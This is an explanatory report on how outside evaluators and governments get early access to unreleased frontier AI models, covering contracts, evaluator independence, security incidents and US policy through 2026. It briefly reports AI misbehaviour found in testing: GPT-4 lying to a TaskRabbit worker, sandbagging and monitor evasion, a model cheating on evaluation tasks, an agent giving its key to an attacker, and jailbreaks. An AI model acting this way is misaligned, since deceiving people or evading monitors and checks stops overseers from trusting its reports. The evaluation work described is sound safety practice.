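# Early Access to Frontier AI Models: Pre-Release Evaluation and Custom Training Arrangements

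## What happens to a model before release, and who is let in

Pre-release access, which many sources call "pre-deployment access," means that people outside the company that built an AI model can use it before the public can. It mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. A developer may give early access to specialists who look for dangerous abilities, government testers, or customers who want to try the model on their own work. In a related arrangement, an outside company has a developer's model trained further for its own use.

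### From training to release

A language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The result can continue any passage but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests, published with the model) notes that expert testers had trouble getting anything revealing out of the model in this raw state. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 towards the answers that human labellers preferred. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the model's answers and the training pushes the model towards high scores. The grader can be as simple as a program that runs the model's code and checks whether it works.

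During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, snapshots. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently. OpenAI analysed both an early version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to follow instructions and the launch version, which had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The early version gave more help with planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods.

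Safeguards include harmlessness training, as well as filters and monitoring, which need not be part of the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and set up the service to pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, has the same weights as another product, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explains in the pair's system card that Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of the blocks for vetted users. Because the same model can be released under two names with different safeguards, testers need to know which configuration they are using.

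Developers also make a helpful-only version of a model, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that before releasing GPT-5, the company gave such a version to a panel of experts, who worked through biological scenarios they had devised themselves.

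The developer's own staff usually get the model first, and this stage carries its own risks. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of a large jump in ability. According to the model's system card, the company for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, so Anthropic released it only as a limited preview, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. A preview can also be just the first days of a general launch. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying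 ChatGPT users due to follow within days.

Outsiders can enter at any of these points. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 eventually took part, working on early versions and on precursors of the launch version. The company ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, a few days before release. For GPT-4o, a later model, expert testing started on early checkpoints while development was still under way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Outsiders who come in early have time to influence the model but test a version that won't be released, while those who come in during the last week test something close to the final product when the developer has little time left to change it.

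### Who the outsiders are

Independent evaluators are organisations that specialise in testing models. METR measures how far models can work on their own, SecureBio tests knowledge of virology, and Apollo Research has examined OpenAI's models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Their aims are partly scientific. METR says it evaluates models to understand them and to try out how a third-party evaluator might work with a developer, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations. Some outside assessors never run the model. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model adversarially to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders could have repeated work on that scale, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results, and changed the procedure after their comments.

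Government institutes want early warning of risks to the public and to national security. The two main ones are America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which both test models under agreements with the developers. Under their earlier names, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint pre-deployment test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has pointed out that the institutes used METR's tasks in that work, so the two kinds of tester are not entirely separate.

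Customers mostly want to know whether the new model does their work better than the old one, and whether to build a product on it. Before the release of Fable 5, customers with early access ran their own tests, and Anthropic included their feedback in its launch announcement. Such feedback can be sincere, but the seller chooses what to publish, and it concerns the model's usefulness far more than its dangers.

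### Can it, would it, and do the safeguards hold

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance, using prompts, tools or training. This work is called elicitation. A simple example is giving the model a second attempt after it sees its error message. A larger one is building a scaffold, the software around a model that provides tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical scaffold. It sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes out a thought and then an action, and the scaffold carries out the action on a virtual machine and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next turn.

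Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, but the models kept refusing. In a task that called for a phishing attack on a consenting student, about 6% of the agent's actions were refusals. The human overseer replaced each refusal with a sentence announcing a plan, and the model usually continued from there. Capability test results are often reported as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

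A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when nobody pushes it. In its automated alignment assessment of Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic looked for deception and cooperation with misuse, and found a low level of both. It helps testers to see the raw chain of thought, the model's unedited written reasoning before its answer, which developers usually hide from users. A remark there that the customer database in the exercise looks invented, for example, would be a sign of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Testers also look for sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms, for instance by failing chemistry questions that it could answer. OpenAI has given several evaluators direct access to the chain of thought because some sandbagging may be visible nowhere else. Even the chain of thought can fail to reveal it. OpenAI reported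 in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitors.

A third job is testing the safeguards, usually called red teaming, in which people attack the filters and the refusal training to see what gets through. In 2023, OpenAI used the term for nearly everything its outside experts did with GPT-4. By 2025, it used the term only for stress tests of safeguards and had a separate term, expert probing, for specialists' assessments of how useful the model's help would be.

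The distinction matters because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. If a model declines to discuss a dangerous virus, the tester sees a safeguard work once but learns nothing about the model's knowledge of virology. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several biological tests, so Anthropic took some of the published figures from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead. Tests of the safeguards, however, have to run on the version that users will get.

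How closely a tester can examine a model depends on the type of access. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs, for example by sending prompts and reading the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each candidate for the next word, or the ability to fine-tune the model through an interface. White-box access gives the tester full use of the internals, including the ability to trace activity inside the network while it produces an answer.

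### The first outside tests and their critics

Outside evaluation of this kind goes back to GPT-4. OpenAI gave access to several experts, including a team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called ARC Evals, which later became METR. The team investigated whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. It put the model in a simple scaffold that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate jobs to copies of itself. It wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

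It could not, at least in the versions ARC tried. People remember the exercise for a smaller episode, in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

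The negative result was limited evidence about the launched model. ARC could not fine-tune the model it tested, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Both differences affect whether an agent can manage a long task. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the launched model reliably.

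Kinniment and colleagues published a fuller study in December 2023, after ARC Evals had become METR. They tested four agents, one of them built on a pre-release version of GPT-4, on twelve tasks that ranged from finding a password in a file system to the phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that the scores set no upper limit on the risk from a model, since better scaffolds or fine-tuning could make the same model a more capable agent. Less is public about ARC Evals' other early test, of Anthropic's Claude 2. The Claude agent in the study ran on an earlier model, Claude 1.3, so its scores don't show how Claude 2 performed.

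A year after GPT-4's release, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had no standing place in the developers' release process, although many people in AI safety assumed it did. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Stein-Perlman found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities. In that case, Google DeepMind gave UK AISI access to Gemini models, but with the safety training left in and without permission to fine-tune.

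The companies did use outside red teams, but Stein-Perlman did not accept this as a substitute for outside evaluation teams. In the essay's rough figures, a red teamer is a subject expert who spends about ten hours trying out the model, while an evaluation team brings a set of tests that took some 10,000 hours to develop. Stein-Perlman also wanted evaluators to have deeper access than users will get, for a reason that still holds: if people with extra access fail to draw out a dangerous ability, that is better evidence that ordinary users will fail too.

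Stein-Perlman granted that sharing a model early risks leaks, and Anthropic had said that working with METR took a good deal of scientific and engineering support. The essay replied that deep access might well be hard to provide, but ordinary access through an API should not be. One reader commented that an unnamed employee of a developer had called outside evaluators very slow and worse than the company at eliciting capabilities. That may have been true, but outside evaluators are still useful, partly because they give the public information that does not come from the company.

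In 2024 METR clarified that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide oversight, though its admirers had described its role in stronger terms. The confusion was understandable, because an old homepage of ARC Evals described Anthropic and OpenAI as current partners and raised the idea of certifying companies one day. The tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform the release decision.

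Access has widened a great deal since then. METR's list of evaluation reports has none between March 2023 and August 2024, then eleven made in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic by September 2026, though partnership does not always mean access before release. Anthropic now has outsiders test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In its system card for Mythos 5, it cited METR's testing in support of its own conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research. Outside review has also expanded from single models to whole risk reports, and some evaluators work within the developer's own systems for a period as embedded assessors. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Progress is still uneven. As late as January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier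 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, little technical information that they could verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work.

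## How independent evaluators are chosen and what they sign

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so the developer usually picks the evaluator and sets the terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, writes that developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go based on what is most likely to produce a meaningful result. It also notes that few organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

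### Ways in

AI companies invite most evaluators directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind chose the outside testers of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model for their expertise and did not name them. Without names, outsiders cannot judge testers' competence or independence. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, was later able to name Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. By then, Google DeepMind was also checking candidates for commercial and governance ties.

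Open applications are rarer. At the end of 2024, in *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next frontier models. It asked for new evaluations of dangerous abilities, or for controlled demonstrations of serious harm that people could not already cause with widely used models. It said the programme would not replace its formal testing. A researcher with a good idea but no contacts at the company could gain access this way, though OpenAI still chose among the applicants.

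Some evaluators have a standing partnership with a developer. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's partnership reports, eight of which cover OpenAI models. A standing partner has already passed the security checks and knows the developer's systems, which helps when there are only two or three weeks for testing, but it also risks losing the partnership.

It matters who chooses the evaluator because a developer could deliberately pick a lenient one, and even a good evaluator has to consider whether the developer will invite it back. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It disclosed that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and had dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its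 main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible, but readers would not have known about them without the disclosure.

Developers can also have a say in which individuals work on an evaluation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI, in its autumn 2026 arrangements, could often approve each member of an assessor's team. The developer may still choose the auditor when the law requires an audit. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

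### The contract, clause by clause

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The excerpts seem to come from more than one agreement, since the evaluator is the "Supplier" in some passages and the "Receiving Party" in another. An individual evaluator's contract may therefore not include every term below.

The definition of confidential information is very broad. It covers whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work under the contract, and the contract's terms. It also covers OpenAI's non-public models and everything they produce. If an evaluator asks an unreleased model a question, both the answer and any score the evaluator calculates from it are confidential.

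Each version or snapshot of a model counts as public or non-public depending on its status when the evaluator wants to publish. Results from the launch version therefore become easier to publish after launch, but results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version can stay confidential because the public never gets those versions.

The evaluator may use its work for research, publication and teaching as long as the use is non-commercial and reveals nothing confidential without advance written permission. OpenAI must also review and approve the text in writing before anyone publishes it, so it can withhold approval even when the text reveals nothing confidential. The company says in its post that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit it to those grounds.

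For most information, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, and details of how a company trains its models could well qualify. Two years is also a long time in this field. METR's reports on GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much later model, are less than two years apart.

The evaluator can publish sooner if OpenAI approves or if the results come from the publicly available version. It may also use information it already had, information that became public through no fault of its own, and information its staff worked out without access to OpenAI's secrets. If a law or court order requires disclosure, the evaluator may comply, but it must try to limit what it reveals and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts contains an exception for an evaluator who finds a serious danger and wants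 to warn the public.

An evaluator that can't get approval to publish can wait for the launch, repeat its tests on the public model and publish those results. OpenAI confirmed in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey that this needs no permission. By launch, however, the company has already decided to release the model, and the evaluator no longer has the versions with fewer safeguards.

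Other developers have described their terms only in outline. The table draws on the two Future of Life Institute comparisons. The entries on xAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Anthropic's data storage date from 2025.

| Developer | Publishing findings from before release | Pay | Storage of evaluators' prompts and the model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | After company review, with possible redactions | Not stated | None |
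| OpenAI | After company approval | Offered to all assessors | None on request, where technically feasible |
| Google DeepMind | Company publishes its own summary | For the evaluator's time | None, unless the evaluator agrees to share |
| xAI | After company review, with possible redactions | Not stated | None |
| Z.ai | No approval needed after release | Not stated | None |

Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but they help only if there are results to publish. In 2026, the company told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release.

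### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both. It says no payment depends on the results, and Google DeepMind gives a similar assurance. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a firm that depends on repeat contracts still has a reason to please its client. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about overseers who depend financially on the companies they oversee. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator has to take money directly from the company it evaluates.

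METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mostly from donations, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. These tokens are worth a lot of money. In 2026, a thief who obtained one of METR's access keys used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it might be able to buy tokens for public models if it had to, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model.

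### How independent is "independent"?

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note on independence. In it, METR wrote that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not change METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone because of the review.

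Even so, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said so in the report and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR needed OpenAI's consent to publish a good deal of the report. METR did not trust its own measurement of the model, which had cheated on many of the tasks, so it based its conclusion about the model's abilities partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. It also drew on incidents inside OpenAI that the company had disclosed to it. METR could freely publish anything that rested only on information that had since become public.

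The Future of Life Institute judges an evaluator's independence by its institutional ties, freedom to choose its methods, autonomy in access and freedom to publish. METR does well on the first two, since it took no payment and ran its own tests, so its judgement can fairly be called independent. Its legal position was not independent, because it relied on OpenAI for access and publication.

There is a good case for letting developers review reports. METR calls it very reasonable for a developer to check that a report does not accidentally reveal its intellectual property. A developer that can check the text will also share more with evaluators, including training details that would help a rival. Reports might also contain hazardous details, such as steps from a biology test that an attacker could use. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a detailed description of safeguards can help people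 get around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for much more rigorous outside checks, also accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

The argument against letting developers review reports before publication is that they have an interest in the result. A developer can delay its approval until after the launch, and an evaluator that expects objections may soften a finding before anyone asks. Readers may not learn that something is missing. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, they could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

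These arguments support a check for secrets and hazards, but not an open-ended right of approval. A contract can allow the first without granting the second. Apollo Research's November 2026 terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Common rules may follow. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

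### Earning trust with an unreleased model

Developers expect evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive access before receiving it, and aim to share only the information the work requires. The defence think tank RUSI accepts the need for security, but its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns should not impede evaluations that are critical for safety. Evaluators can help prevent this by having their protections in place early.

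METR has published a description of its protections as of February 2026. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for the model, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab".

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and puts the level at the front of document and channel names so that nobody has to remember it. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which developer is involved, when the testing takes place and what the model can do, and only they can run the model and read its output. They also work in a secret copy of METR's agent and analysis code, because changes to the shared copy could reveal confidential information.

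Much of the policy deals with ordinary carelessness. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the bettor knows. Even a truthful "no, we don't have access to that model" is a leak, because refusing to answer the same question next time would sound like a yes. New staff practise answering mock questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

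METR's technical controls also limit who can access what. Staff sign in through a central system that accepts only a phishing-resistant method, and most services also require an approved device. An internal server checks that every request to a model is authorised, and the evaluation platform shows researchers only the transcripts they have permission to see. METR also collects logs from most of its systems and searches them for signs of compromised accounts.

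These measures did not prevent two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treats both incidents as near-misses.

The first began in March, when a researcher with no sensitive access ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI-written application on the server was supposed to require a login, but a fault silently disabled it. An attacker found the server and got an agent's access key by asking the agent for it. The key worked only for public models. METR took weeks to notice the theft, partly because large evaluations of unreleased models had accustomed its staff to heavy use and odd error messages. The tokens were also free, so no bill alerted anyone.

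In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left unpublished data open to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold results only from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive output. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

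METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, added alerts for unusual spending and hired a head of security. In both cases the weak point was outside the carefully guarded core systems, first on a personal server and then in a database that someone had filled with the wrong data. Anyone who arranges an evaluation should ask about such systems too, because a codename doesn't protect transcripts that end up in the wrong database.

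### Keeping the test questions from the developer

Evaluators also need to protect their test questions. When they test a model through the developer's API, every question passes through the developer's servers. If the developer kept the questions and trained on them, the next model could score well without being more capable. The usual protection is zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers.

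OpenAI offers to switch off data retention on request, but told the Future of Life Institute that this is not always technically possible before release. An evaluator with valuable test questions should therefore settle this before sending any. It could hold back some questions until the public version is available with retention switched off, though those results would come too late to inform the release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Companies that sign it promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' test data without express permission. Either way, the evaluator has to rely on a promise because it can't see what the developer keeps.

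A developer can also obtain test questions by paying for them. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were new and unpublished, so that they could not have appeared in models' training data. The following month, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). It later emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

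The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to OpenAI's funding of the math benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats the post's claim that they did not know of OpenAI's role. The mathematicians had agreed to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

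Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement did not, however, stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

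None of this proves that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. But a verbal promise that outsiders could not check is weak support for a headline result. Written terms on who may see the questions, and the right to disclose who paid for them, would have prevented most of the dispute.

Epoch AI's remedy was a further set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on problems of similar difficulty whose solutions OpenAI held, that would be a warning sign. The protection is partial, because OpenAI still gets the questions, and a company with good mathematicians could work out the answers itself.

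## Government testers and the law

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. Government testing in Britain also depends on developers' consent. The European Union comes closest to a legal requirement, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. It is harder to say what developers can refuse in practice, because in June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline without any law on testing.

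### CAISI's agreements

CAISI is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Its first agreements, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public disclosure of the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and they did not cover some frontier developers.

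CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions pre-deployment evaluations and other research.

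By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce brings in experts from other agencies. Specialists with security clearances can ask questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods, which private evaluators can't easily match.

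CAISI is struggling. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

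Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. The agreements still give developers a channel to government experts, but CAISI's tests are worth little as public evidence while the results stay private.

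### The June order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route for early access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The agencies first had to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, uses the benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

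A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that description. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also work together to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

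A developer planning a staged release has to count the 30 days back from the planned release to the first of those partners, which may come well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version had the shorter period.

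The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. NIST has only a consulting role, although its office CAISI had done the government's frontier testing until then.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by the August deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way. But the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

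The public therefore knows only roughly which models the scheme covers. The benchmark tests hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The threshold is classified, so developers can't tell from public documents whether their models exceed it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Joining also creates a security risk for developers, because officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and the answers would be stored in federal systems that attackers have good reason to target.

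The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since there are currently none. Bringing in the research centres would take time from a testing period limited to 30 days, but publishing the criteria would not.

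### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much older power, export control, and sent Anthropic a directive barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not sort users by nationality at a few hours' notice.

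The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that CNN's sources named Amazon as the partner that found it. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but others could check its claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same ability.

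Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrower jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

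The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In his letter to the company, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including for future models. The department kept the right to bring back the licensing requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

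Early access remains voluntary in law. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, including export control. Even before the Fable directive, *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order only as "voluntary in form".

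Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of partners. OpenAI called this step voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees "a backdoor licensing regime" made from existing powers. Critics also point out that an informal system has no published criteria and no appeals process.

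Giving the government early access is less voluntary than it was in May 2026, at least for models that are good at hacking. A developer can decline without breaking a rule, but it knows that officials can stop a product by sending a letter. The Fable case shows that taking part in government testing gives a company no protection afterwards, which is a reason for a developer to want clearer rules. It does not show the government punishing a refusal, since Anthropic had cooperated.

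### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control, set out in The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*:

1. internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment
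2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It doesn't specify what the auditor must test, so an auditor could satisfy the text by examining a company's monitoring system without testing any unreleased model. But the accord covers a wider range of risks than the June order, including biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems unintentionally.

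At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company also aims to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The companies have less than a month to hire an auditor, so those without one will probably turn to an evaluator they already know.

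The administration has used firmer language about incidents than about testing. In October, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the statement came with no known means of monitoring or punishment. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, later said it was considering mandatory reporting. The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

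### Britain's access, and the American request to go first

UK AISI, which came out of the first international AI safety summit in 2023, has more money and staff than CAISI. But its position is weaker in one respect, because Britain has no major frontier developer. The institute relies on voluntary agreements, so it needs American companies to keep cooperating and the US government not to object.

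In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

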